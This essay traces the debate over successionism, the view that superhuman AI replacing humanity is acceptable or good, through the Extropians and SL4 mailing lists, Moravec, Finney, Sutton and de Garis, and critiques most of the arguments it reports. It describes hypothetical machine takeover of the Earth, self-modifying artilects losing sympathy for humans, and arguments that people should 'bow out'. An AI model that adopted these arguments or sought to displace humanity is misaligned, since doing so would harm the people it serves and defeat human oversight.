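# Should superhuman AI replace humanity? The debate on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists

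## The two mailing lists and what it means for AI to succeed humanity

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI far more capable than people to replace humanity. Members of two mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, argued about this at length in the 1990s and early 2000s, years before the view had a name. Most of them were transhumanists, who thought people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. Many also expected machines to overtake human intelligence within a few decades, so they saw what should happen to humanity afterwards as a practical question.

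### The Extropians list

The Extropians mailing list grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine started in 1988 by Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, and his friend Tom Morrow. They meant the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. The first issue had a run of just 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000). The mailing list followed in 1991, according to Extropy Institute, which More and Morrow set up a year later to promote their ideas. The Institute also ran conferences, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, thinks the list was perhaps the most important thing it did.

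At first only Institute members and other paying subscribers could take part in the list, and most of them already knew one another, according to *List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (1998), a notice to subscribers. The fee was dropped in about 1995, and strangers began to join. In July 1996 the list moved to a new server under a new administrator, David McFadzean, and posts began appearing in a web archive. To mark the move, More posted *The Extropian Principles* (1996), the movement's statement of shared attitudes, for newcomers who might not have read it. Four years later the list was still free and unmoderated, as E. Shaun Russell (2000) wrote in *Extropians Mailing List --Approval Procedure*, although the Institute had started asking new subscribers for contact details after some personal attacks.

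Bostrom remembers Anders Sandberg, Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, Hal Finney and Robin Hanson as among the more thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s, though he concedes that the quality of transhumanist email varied, "putting it mildly". *A double feature on the Extropians*, a later retrospective, adds the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Bostrom himself. Its author was surprised by how much of today's argument about AI and human extinction members had already covered in 1996. Some of the discussion was organised. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson asked 34 people to comment on the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge's idea of the singularity. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and anyone on the list could join in from 6 to 20 September 1998.

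One of those invited was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then eighteen. In February 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) explained in *Skeptics Take on the Extropian Concept* that he had unsubscribed from the list. He thought Extropian culture helped the technologies he cared about by bringing in recruits and encouraging researchers, but that there were more efficient paths for someone willing to devote their life to the goal. He also had no patience with threads on sex and fashion. He later rejoined, and he also started lists of his own.

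### SL4

Yudkowsky announced the earlier of these in *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), for people who could offer time, brains, influence or money. SL4 came next. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000, five months before the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), where Yudkowsky became a research fellow.

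SL4 stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of reactions to future technology. Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* explains that a person's level depends on which technologies they can face with "calm acceptance"; lower levels then seem boring and higher ones flaky. Level 4 includes minds far beyond the human and the end of life as people know it. People soon began using the scale to describe whatever fascinated them. In *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky (2000) objected that he had meant to measure what no longer shocked a person, and that by this standard New Agers were at about minus three, "since they can still be impressed by pyramids".

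SL4's name marked it as a list for people who had got past astonishment at superhuman AI and wanted to discuss what followed from it. Anyone could post almost anything to Extropians, but SL4 had moderators. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics over the basics. Its archive is therefore probably a poor guide to what sceptics thought. SL4's membership overlapped heavily with that of Extropians. According to SL4's chat page, many of the same people used its chat room and the Extropy Institute's.

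SL4 had almost no activity by 2011, when a member proposed closing it. Wei Dai, a longtime member of both SL4 and Extropians, hosts archives of both lists. The Extropians archive holds about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. After technical trouble, members rebuilt the list on a new platform as extropy-chat, which is still running. The Extropians and extropy-chat archives together hold about 256,000 messages, with a gap of about a year and a half between them.

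### The vocabulary

The first term newcomers met was *Singularity*, which on these lists meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the changes that follow from it. A participant in a 1996 exchange, *Extropian Form Letter*, credited the term to Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, but the metaphor is older. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the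 means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon after.

The definition leaves open what happens to people. In September 1998, Vinge told the Extropians that the idea placed no restriction on what the world would look like afterwards. Hanson had hoped for something definite enough to criticise, and concluded with some exasperation that Vinge meant little more than that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

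A *superintelligence*, often "SI" in the posts, is a mind far more capable than any human in practically every field. Bostrom's definition, restated in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), expressly includes scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom. List members also used *Power*, a slang word from Vinge's fiction, for a superintelligent being, whether it began as a human or as a program. They imagined these beings on a very large scale. In July 1999, in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) was already dismissing the "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet, as obsolete, arguing that it would melt if it used a star's full output.

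*Posthuman* is a more ambiguous term. It covers any being that descends from humans, or that humans made, and whose abilities far exceed theirs. A woman who had improved her own mind for three centuries would be a posthuman, and so would a robot that had never been human. A list member could therefore look forward to a "posthuman future" without saying whether enhanced humans or machines would live in it.

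*Uploading* means copying or moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer. As Bostrom describes it, technicians would scan a brain in enough detail to reconstruct its network of neurons, perhaps by slicing it thinly and photographing the slices under powerful microscopes. They would then run a model of that network on a very fast computer. The resulting mind could live in a robot body or in a virtual world. Transhumanists disagree about whether it would be the same person or only somebody with that person's memories.

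A *seed AI* is an AI built to improve its own design until it becomes superintelligent. Programmers write a moderately intelligent program that can modify its own code. It makes itself a little smarter, then uses that added intelligence to find further improvements. This process could stall. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky cited EURISKO, an early self-modifying program that could not program new domains for itself, and he allowed that More might be right to expect a bottleneck, quite possibly at the human level. If the process did not stall, a small group of programmers could start it and end up with a superintelligence, so their views on humanity's claim to survive would matter a great deal.

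### Four claims

Goertzel describes the Extropians as both "working toward the obsolescence of the human race through AI and robots" and trying to move human personalities into better bodies and faster hardware. He treats these aims as parts of a single programme, but people who share the second may well be horrified by the first. Deciding whether such people count as successionists requires a more exact idea of what a successionist believes.

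The word "successionism" is newer than the debate, and its origin is obscure. It was in use by October 2025, when *The Memetics of AI Successionism* examined why such views might spread whether or not they are true. In the Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the journalist Sigal Samuel applies it to technologists who would hand the world over to AI. She describes the view as gaining ground over the past decade, though the Extropians had discussed the subject at length before that. She points to 2015, when Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism".

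At least four different claims travel under the name:

1. Prediction: superhuman AI will take humanity's place.
2. Permission: this would be acceptable, in the sense that whoever brought it about, or let it happen, would do no wrong.
3. Preference: it would be good, in the sense that the world would be better for it.
4. Duty: people ought to bring it about.

Successionism here means the view that it would be permissible or preferable for AI to succeed humanity, or, in its most demanding form, that there is a duty to let this happen. Predicting that it will happen is not successionism, and some of the people who took the prediction most seriously were appalled by it. In March 2000, when SL4 was five weeks old, a member posted a newspaper report about Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy had warned that new technologies, including self-copying intelligent robots, could cause "something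 like extinction" within two generations, and he concluded that he might one day be morally obliged to stop his own work. Greg A (2000), replying under *washington post article*, did not want a successor either, but he proposed pressing on with automation while restraining its growth, so that it would not dilute "our essential humanity".

People who think only that it is permissible for AI to replace humanity are easiest to find among libertarians, and Goertzel reports that the vast majority of Extropians were radical libertarians. *Alignment and succession* points out that machines could displace people without violating anyone's property rights. A libertarian who thinks only force and fraud are wrong would not object to that. He may still doubt that it will happen, hope that it doesn't, and feel no obligation to help.

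Someone else might think that a universe of greater minds would be better than ours but deny that anyone may impose it on people who would refuse. These views are compatible, just as most of us can believe that a miser's money would do more good elsewhere without believing that we may take it. This person holds the preference but rejects both the permission and the duty, and can also think the prediction is false.

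Duty is the exception to the pattern, because if people ought to do something, they must also be permitted to do it. But someone can still accept the duty without accepting the other two claims. Samuel met people who argued that AIs could become our moral superiors and that it would therefore be wrong to keep them down. This argument rests on what humans would owe the machines. A person could accept it while expecting humanity to fail in that duty, and even while suspecting that fulfilling it would not make the world better.

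Writers often shift from one claim to another, sometimes within a sentence. *The Singularitarian Principles*, a manifesto from Yudkowsky's circle, define a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to that end. The definition combines a preference with something close to a duty, but it endorses only the arrival of a new mind, and a Singularitarian may expect to be there to enjoy the results. In January 2026 More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, another veteran of the list, held a reunion debate online. The same ambiguity appears in Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), which carried a commentary by Giulio Prisco, who is persuaded that the future belongs to superhuman AI and wants people to regard AIs as "our mind children". His remark about the future could be a forecast or a welcome, but it is apparently not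 a call for replacement, since he also hopes for peaceful coexistence.

### Four kinds of replacement

How humanity disappears also matters. The gentlest route is for people to change gradually into posthumans, by enhancing their brains or uploading, until nobody with an ordinary human mind is left. In *Extropian Form Letter*, a 1996 exchange, Damien Sullivan wanted it to happen this way. He wrote that everyone would be dead if Nazi scientists triggered the Singularity, but that if "nice" people did, he might be spared, uploaded or "even transcended". Whether such a change counts as replacement depends on the unsettled question of whether an upload is the same person or a lifelike copy of someone who has died.

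People might instead die out by choice, living full lives, having few or no children, and leaving the world to machines. Someone who regards uploading as suicide and would fight any machine that harmed or dispossessed people could accept this outcome, because nobody alive would lose anything they wanted to keep.

In a less comfortable scenario, machines outcompete people by doing every job better and more cheaply. People lose their wages, then their property and influence, and eventually the means to live, though nobody breaks a law. Someone who thinks a place in the world belongs to whoever can hold it in fair competition might accept this outcome. The same person could despise a humanity that stopped having children or remade itself to keep up, and condemn machines that won by violence.

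The remaining route is killing, and a person could coherently accept it while rejecting the gentler ones. They might hold that humanity should end only if a mind wiser than any human has worked out that it should. On this view, a superintelligence's verdict is a good reason for humanity to end, but fashion and market pressure are not. Yudkowsky's 1998 argument, which ranked the creation of superintelligence above human survival, allowed for such a verdict.

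An argument that succeeds for one of these routes may be worthless for another. For example, a couple's freedom to have no children is irrelevant to whether a machine may kill them. We therefore need to ask which of the four claims each argument on the two lists supports, and for which kind of replacement. The answers differ a good deal between Hans Moravec, who thought of robots as humanity's offspring, Hugo de Garis, who thought that godlike machines might be worth more than people, and the young Yudkowsky. They also raise the historical question of how far, and in what sense, the rejection of such arguments became a founding premise of AI safety.

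## Machines as humanity's children: Moravec's argument and its defenders

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" and thought people should hope these machines would outlive them, as parents usually hope their children will. Goertzel describes him as "an Extropian stalwart and hero". Moravec also knew from his own engineering work how limited machines still were. According to Charles Platt's profile *Superhumanism* (1995), he spent most of the 1970s teaching a robot to cross a room, and by 1979 it reached its goal three times out of four, taking five hours to travel 90 feet.

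### Culture and its carriers

Moravec's argument starts from the observation that people inherit genes from their parents and culture (language, skills, everything in the libraries) from whoever teaches them. Culture has always depended on genes because it needed human bodies to carry it. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that machines were ending this dependence. Each year they did more to store and extend culture, and eventually they would be able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next. Human DNA would be "out of a job", and the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", although "usurped" suggests seizure rather than inheritance.

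Culture overtakes biological evolution because it is faster. Under natural selection, each variation has to be tested in a new organism, and most of those organisms don't survive. An animal that learns can try many things in one lifetime, and one with foresight can reject a bad plan without trying it. Moravec points out in *After Life* (1989) that technology was already reproducing in years what had taken evolution millions of years.

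He also estimated when machines would match the human brain. He started with the retina, the best understood large piece of the nervous system. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each carrying some ten signals a second, and a computer-vision program needed at least 100 instructions to calculate one such signal, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec chose a compromise factor of 10,000 and arrived at 10 trillion instructions per second. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

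In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) turned this into a timetable for "universal robots", which would run different programs for different jobs, as personal computers do.

| Years | Million instructions per second | Comparable to | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Perceiving, moving about and handling objects |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
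| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating an action before taking it |
| 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

After that, robots would design their own successors.

*Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec's synopsis of his second book, *Robot*, goes well beyond this prediction. He concedes that the machines could quickly "displace us from existence", but he is less alarmed than most people because he regards them as "ourselves in more potent form". He calls them our best hope of lasting, and concludes that we ought to help them in every way we can and then "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Within a few sentences he moves from a prediction to a preference and then to a duty, with only the family metaphor to connect them. He did have a separate reason for calling machines our best hope. He told Platt that sooner or later people as they are would face something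 they could not deal with, such as a comet, a disease or an unstable sun. That is a good reason to build machines that can live elsewhere, but it doesn't require humans to bow out.

Marvin Minsky took up Moravec's phrase in a *Scientific American* essay, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), concluding that robots will inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children". Surgeons already replace worn-out organs. Minsky argued that in time they will add new parts to the brain and then replace the old ones, and people will have made themselves into machines. He therefore saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them".

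Minsky moves quickly from people with rebuilt brains to newly designed minds that think a million times faster than ours, for whom half a minute might seem as long as a year. A patient who replaces her brain piece by piece has some claim to be the same person at the end, but a newly designed mind would be someone else, so the case for rebuilding brains gives us no reason to be content if such a mind replaces her. Minsky recognised that these minds raise the questions parents face, including how many to have and who should decide what they are like. He also thought we owe it to all the creatures that lived and died in our evolution to make sure their work isn't wasted. But people could do this by surviving and continuing to learn. Successors would be necessary only if human intelligence has nearly reached its limit, as Minsky feared it had.

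Moravec had another argument, which does not require settling questions of identity. In May 2000 Hanson posted a passage from one of Moravec's essays to the Extropians list, saying he especially liked it. Moravec reasons that anything that survives long enough must keep changing to meet new competitors, in directions it does not choose, so every lineage gradually loses its original character. Since evolution can reach the same forms from many starting points, a civilisation of machines would end up indistinguishable from one that also included uploaded humans. He concludes that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry our heritage forward with us or without us.

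This argument proves too much, because if the universe will mould every long-term survivor into the same shape, machines built by some other species would do just as well as ours, and our mind children would have no heritage left to carry. It also compares only the final states. Two people who will both be dead in two hundred years may still care which of them someone kills tomorrow.

### Retirement on Earth and competition in space

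Moravec did not expect machines to replace people immediately. In his 1994 essay he looked forward to a "long, comfortable retirement" for the original human race. Robots would do the productive work, governments would tax the robot companies, and the pension age would fall towards birth. People would build the law into the companies' motives to keep them obedient, and only people would vote. Moravec expected few qualms about keeping "even very superior thinking machines in disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could design a robot to enjoy the role. This treatment of machines as servants fits poorly with his description of them as humanity's offspring when he discusses who should inherit the universe.

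He called these obedient machines "tame" and thought the future belonged to "wild" ones, which he expected to arise in space. People who wanted to grow far beyond human limits would have to give up their legal standing as humans, including police protection, a state income and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would receive enough money to settle elsewhere. Bankrupt companies would also leave research divisions running unsupervised among the asteroids. Moravec called these ex-humans and ex-companies "Exes", and expected them to redesign themselves at will and compete for space, matter and energy.

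They would eventually outgrow the machines on Earth and want the planet too. Moravec told Platt that he didn't think humanity would last long under these conditions, but that "the takeover will be swift and painless". The machines might later recreate their ancestors in simulation, out of historical interest. In this account, the machines at first support humanity as children might support retired parents, but humanity still dies out, unless the simulations count as survivors.

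At least one prominent Extropian took this calmly. Greg Burch, a director of Extropy Institute, recommended *Robot* to the list in a late 1998 review. His misgivings about the last third of the book concerned its very speculative physics and cosmology.

Moravec had sounded much harsher in a 1993 exchange with the writer Mark Dery, which Goertzel quotes. When Dery asked about the social and economic effects of robots, Moravec replied that these were largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He said that unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of the history of life, and that what mattered in the long run was what was left over. Dery said he wouldn't equate failed lineages of reptiles with people at the bottom of society. "But I would," said Moravec. Goertzel found the exchange disturbing, though he thinks Moravec was playing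 devil's advocate, and the pension scheme suggests that Moravec did care what happened to people in the meantime. But comparing people to a rocket stage is a different argument from comparing them to parents. It implies that people matter only for what they launch, and we don't think parents stop mattering once their children leave home. If all that matters is what is left over, it makes no difference whether the survivors are our children.

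### Finney's argument from parenthood

Hal Finney gave the family argument its clearest statement on the Extropians list. In January 2001 another member, Jim Fehlinger, had observed that many outsiders would be horrified by possibilities the list discussed quite calmly, among them the end of humanity once it had produced a superintelligence. Finney (2001), in *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, asked why this should horrify anyone. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

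1. We accept that we will die and that our children will live on.
2. Intelligent machines would be our children too, created by our minds rather than by our bodies.
3. The two kinds of children are fundamentally alike, and we see one as cute and the other as monstrous only because of instinct and culture.
4. Therefore we should not be horrified that we will die and our machines will live on. It matters little whether our descendants are "meat or metal".

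This is a modest form of successionism. Finney argued that people who are content to be outlived by their children have no good reason to object to being outlived by machines. That would make replacement permissible, but he did not argue that machines would be better than people or that anyone had a duty to build them.

Most people accept death because they have no choice, which is hardly approval. Transhumanists were supposed to not accept it at all. Finney was careful to call the belief "conventional", so he was holding outsiders to a view they already had. An Extropian who hoped to live forever could agree with everything said about robots and babies and still object strongly to dying.

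"We will die" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that each of us will die or that everybody will. We expect there to be people after our own deaths, and this expectation is a large part of what makes the thought of dying bearable. Paul Fernhout, a graduate student in ecology and evolution who had spent nine months as a visitor to Moravec's laboratory in 1986, drew a similar distinction in *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?* (Fernhout, 2008), an essay he wrote around 1992 and posted online much later. He points out that a human being lives for about 120 years at most, but the human species has no such limit. Many species have given rise to another and gone on living beside it, often outlasting it. So even if machines are our children, their arrival does not mean that it is time for humanity to go. Fernhout adds that loving a child doesn't make a parent any less keen to live a full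 life.

This seems to me the most damaging reply to the argument, though Finney could narrow his claim to say that if humanity is going to end anyway, perhaps because people choose to have no more children, it is better, or at least no worse, for machines to carry on. The parallel with parenthood is then quite close, since nobody loses a life they wanted to keep.

The comparison between machines and children is not close if the machines cause the deaths. Children normally outlive their parents because they are younger. A son who poisons his mother to get her house can't defend himself by saying that she would have wanted him to outlive her. Moravec assured Platt that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the previous one, but in the same interview he predicted that robots would take over the Earth.

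Fehlinger (2001) saw this weakness within hours and, replying to Finney, recalled that in *Robot* the first Exes would "rule the roost", picking off newcomers as they left the Earth and perhaps holding the Earth hostage. Samantha Atkins (2001) asked where Moravec had written that the Exes would lie in wait for anyone. She thought it very unlikely that they would waste energy "squabbling at the doorway", since space is vast and they would probably value extra hands and minds.

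Moravec's 1994 essay, which describes the same competition, mostly supports Fehlinger. An Ex that fails to keep up with its neighbours is "likely to be eaten", and Moravec thinks this may routinely happen to humans who stay too long on Earth before leaving. He compares those who escape to newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under attack from birds. Others might negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance. Atkins was right that the essay contains no ambush, and she could have cited its hopeful passages. Moravec expects the Exes to settle most conflicts by bargaining, and ex-humans to stay decent, partly because a good reputation is useful. But reputation protects those who have something to trade, and a latecomer from Earth would bring little that a much greater mind could not simply take.

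Atkins's position did not depend on winning this point. She could not see why anyone would call it cold-blooded to work for humanity's transformation, especially if the "stay-at-homes" could do as they wished, short of stopping everyone else. That arrangement is attractive, but under it machines would live beside humanity and would not have to replace anyone.

Finney and Fehlinger also disagreed about why the public recoiled. Finney believed that most people had never heard the argument, and that more of them would accept it once they had. Fehlinger suspected that it might never be possible, or even desirable, to "candy-coat this stuff for the masses". Fehlinger was more realistic, since the Darwinian struggle itself was apparently what upset people, and calling the winners relatives would not change that.

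### What makes a machine a descendant

Suppose the machines harm no one and simply remain after the last human has died. The criterion in Finney's post, that our minds created them, cannot be enough to make them our children. Our minds also created landfill sites and nerve gas, and no one would take comfort in either outlasting us.

*Robot* (Moravec 1999) has a more demanding definition, describing machines that "grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values" as children of our minds. This is much closer to what parents care about, but it means that machines might be our heirs only if they shared our values. Otherwise, they would be something we had made and lost control of.

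We don't demand that human children share our values, but they differ from us only within limits. They often reject their parents' religion and politics, and Fernhout says we sometimes love them all the more for being different. Yet even the most rebellious daughter will know what grief is, enjoy some kind of company and prefer comfort to pain, because she has a human brain and grew up among humans. Parents can therefore be relaxed about other differences. Nothing guarantees that a machine will share these basic traits, and Fernhout thought that mind children would not think or feel as we do, if only because they would face different problems in surviving.

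The difference could also grow. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), Charles T. Rubin notes that biological evolution builds new structures on top of old ones, which may be why people have kept some of the reptile's brain. Machines that design themselves can discard whatever they don't want, and writers who dwell on human defects give them little reason to keep the qualities we like most. Rubin asks why such a machine would regard an unsuccessful competitor as a "parent" rather than as "prey", which is the more natural label.

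Moravec's partial answer was that his Exes would have a "constitution", a set of basic principles that they rarely changed, so that ex-humans might keep their decency and ex-companies much of their corporate law. But he also expected constitutions to evolve by natural selection, so these inherited principles would last only as long as they helped the Exes compete.

The hardest case is a machine that keeps nothing we value. An example would be self-copying factories, the first designed by humans, that spread from asteroid to asteroid and turn each into more factories, without any curiosity, affection or pleasure. We could call them our offspring, but that would not give us a reason to be glad that they survived us. We are glad when our children outlive us because they will have lives of their own and may look after some of the things we cared about. Finney's argument works only for machines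 that give us similar reasons. What exactly those machines would have to preserve is a separate question.

Finney had come close to stating this condition two months earlier, in November 2000, when he puzzled over the title of Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He wrote that the title would be odd if Joy only meant that we might wipe ourselves out, since nobody would say that the future didn't need the dodo. He preferred another reading, in which machines might become more creative, more intelligent and "more *human*" than we are, so that our mind children could carry on humanity's legacy by themselves. He added that Joy never makes this point. On this reading, the successors qualify by having the qualities we prize in ourselves, which is a good deal more than having been created by our minds. Even so, people do not usually have to be needed to be allowed to stay, just as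 a grandmother does not lose the right to her own house because her family can manage without her.

Finney also dismissed the revulsion people feel at robots as the product of "millions of years of evolution and centuries of culture". He may be right, but the love of children is also a product of evolution and culture, and his argument relies on that love to make people welcome the machines. If an evolutionary origin is a reason to dismiss the revulsion, it seems to be a reason to dismiss the love as well.

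Fernhout had a more practical worry, that the new designs might be unstable. Machines could exterminate humanity and then die out themselves for some unexpected reason. He was encouraged by the hydra, a brainless pond animal about five millimetres long that has been around for at least tens of millions of years. Intelligence is one of many ways to survive, and a large brain might even be a handicap to a hydra. This undercuts Moravec's claim that intelligent machines are the best hope for the long term. If humanity is to give up its life for these machines, as a parent might for a child, it should have some reason to think they will survive. Fernhout ended up expecting people and machines to coexist, though in the gloomier version they would do so much as people and cockroaches do.

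### Sutton, Page and the charge of speciesism

Moravec's phrase "mind children" is in use again. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host congratulated his guests, all AI workers, on belonging to the last generation that would need to think about procreating biologically, since people could in future upload themselves instead. This idea is rather different from Moravec's, because a person who uploads is trying to avoid having heirs.

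The best-known current defender of succession is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), Sutton gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable: no government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. He concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans.

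Patel accepted all four steps. They support only a prediction, so one can accept them without being a successionist. Sutton acknowledged that some possible outcomes were bad. He made a separate case for welcoming succession, which he saw as a major transition in the history of the universe, from things that replicate without understanding how they work to things that intelligent beings design. He thought we could regard the machines as our offspring and be proud of them, or decide that they are not us and be horrified. This felt to him like a choice, though he found it strange that people held such strong views about something they could choose.

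Moravec and Finney argued that we should welcome the machines because they are our children. But if the machines are our children only because we have chosen to welcome them, we still need a reason for that choice.

Patel replied that kinship would not settle the matter anyway. Nazis were humans, he said, and if we knew that the next generation would be Nazis, we would be very worried about handing them power. When Sutton suggested that people's attitude to AI depends on how they feel about change, Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that he would want to know which kind AI would bring. He thought we should treat AI as sensible parents treat children, trying to give it good values without planning its career. Sutton asked whether there were any values we could all agree on. Patel didn't think so, but pointed out that this has never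 stopped people from educating their children. I think Patel has the stronger argument. He takes the family comparison more seriously than Sutton does, since raising children is most of what parents do.

Sutton added an important condition, that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument, because if nobody can coordinate the world well enough to prevent succession, nobody can coordinate it well enough to make sure that everyone has agreed to it. Moravec's argument had the same problem thirty years earlier. He told Platt that the market would offer people a choice, because they could decide whether to buy a housecleaning robot and, later, whether to upgrade it. But buying a robot to clean the bathroom doesn't mean agreeing to be replaced by machines, and Moravec himself also said that progress "is inflicted on people"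 and compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder.

虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), reports on a new interview in which Moravec, now in his late seventies, says that AI is broadly on the track he predicted. He still regards replacement as a natural change of generations and sees no evil in it, though he allows that it may end in an Oedipal conflict. He admits that he was seriously mistaken in expecting advanced AI to consist of modules that people programmed for particular abilities, whereas neural networks develop their abilities from data. He concludes that people cannot fully control them by writing code, and will have to make way for them regardless. This weakens Sutton's claim to Patel that designed intelligence is intelligence we understand. It does more damage to Moravec's own argument, because the comfortable retirement he envisaged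 for humanity depended on building the law into the machines' motives, and his definition of mind children depended on their sharing our values. He still accepts replacement, although he has given up much of his reason for expecting either condition to be met.

The other argument in current use is the charge of speciesism, which Larry Page reportedly made against Elon Musk. Speciesism, a term from debates about animals, means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Moravec made a similar point in 1989, when he wrote that only "human chauvinists" would see any advantage in a genetically engineered superhuman over other robots. Twelve years before Page made the charge, Rubin had found it implicit in the case for human extinction. He explained that if human beings are just one passing biological arrangement, it looks like prejudice to think that we deserve a better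 fate than other extinct species.

This has some force as an objection to "meat or metal" prejudice. Finney and Page are probably right that if a machine could suffer as a person does, it would be hard to justify ignoring its pain because it was made of silicon. But it does not follow that people should give way to machines. Opponents of speciesism usually want to protect weaker creatures from stronger ones that find them useful or inconvenient, and the same principle would protect us from superintelligent machines. A machine that took the Earth from its inhabitants because they were only human would itself be speciesist. To justify the displacement, someone would have to show that the machine's interests count for more than ours, and neither its descent from us nor its equality with us can show that.

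## Greater minds as worth more than human ones: de Garis and the artilects

Like Moravec, the Australian AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected machines to overtake people, but he cared less about whether they would be our children. He thought a single sufficiently powerful mind would be worth more than the whole human race, and he was prepared to risk humanity to get one.

De Garis studied mathematics and physics, took up AI at forty, and spent most of the 1990s in Japan trying to build an artificial brain. By 2000 he had a machine that could handle nearly 100 million artificial neurons, roughly a thousandth of the number in a human brain. He was uneasy about this work from early on. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he predicted that the main political question of the next century would be which species should dominate the planet, and he called for a world conference on it.

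### What an artilect would be

De Garis coined "artilect", from "artificial intellect", for a machine with godlike intelligence, trillions of trillions of times greater than a human's. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he added that a true artilect would redesign itself by trial and error. He accepted that engineers would also build clever machines that stayed obedient, but did not count these as artilects.

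De Garis doubted that artilects would stay friendly, because a machine that changes itself needs some way to tell whether a change is an improvement. It can judge its lower-level parts by its higher-level ones, but it has nothing higher by which to judge the top level. In biology the only test is survival, and de Garis suspected that artilects would have to use the same one. They might then lose any sympathy for humans that their designers had given them. He overlooked the possibility that a machine could judge a proposed change to its aims by the aims it already had, and refuse it.

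The word "godlike" rests on a calculation. It appears most fully in the book that de Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, drafted four years before its publication:

1. If chips went on shrinking at the usual rate, by 2020 a single atom would store one bit.
2. An artilect the size of an asteroid would contain about 10⁴⁰ atoms, and so 10⁴⁰ bits.
3. Each bit could flip between 0 and 1 about 10¹⁵ times a second, which gives 10⁵⁵ flips a second.
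4. A human brain has about 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, each carrying some ten bits a second, which gives 10¹⁶.

The artilect would therefore be about 10³⁹ times faster than a human brain. An eighty-year human life amounts to about 10²⁵ flips, so de Garis concluded that an artilect could process the equivalent of 10³⁰ human lives every second.

The date was wrong, since ordinary memory chips in 2020 still used a great many atoms for each bit. A more serious problem is that the figure of 10³⁹ measures how much computing matter could do, which indicates very little about how intelligent the result would be. De Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, conceded that "massive computational speed and size do not automatically equate to massive intelligence", although he thought they were prerequisites. In a 2008 paper, also called *The Artilect War*, he noted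 that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's processing rate and were still "far from being intelligent by human standards". He expected neuroscientists to supply the missing design, using molecule-sized robots to explore the brain.

### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis predicted that humanity would split over whether to build artilects. He called those in favour Cosmists, because they take a cosmic view, and those against Terrans, from the Latin for earth. Terrans reason that nobody could be sure how artilects would treat people, so the only way to eliminate the risk is never to build them. Cosmists accept the risk, which to a Terran makes them worse than any mass murderer in history. Cosmists regard stopping the artilects as a kind of "deicide".

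A third party, the Cyborgs, would add artificial components to their own brains and become artilects themselves. Some of them hoped this would end the conflict. De Garis thought this naive, because it would work only if everybody changed at the same rate. He calculated that a grain of sugar had trillions of times the potential computing capacity of a human brain. He argued that a mother who put such a grain into her baby's head would kill the baby, because only about a trillionth of its thinking would still be human. If he himself grew to the size of an asteroid, his old self would be a negligible part of the new one, so he might as well build an artilect from scratch and treat it as his child. Many Extropians hoped to become posthuman through this kind of enhancement, so they found his Cyborgs more troubling than his Cosmists.

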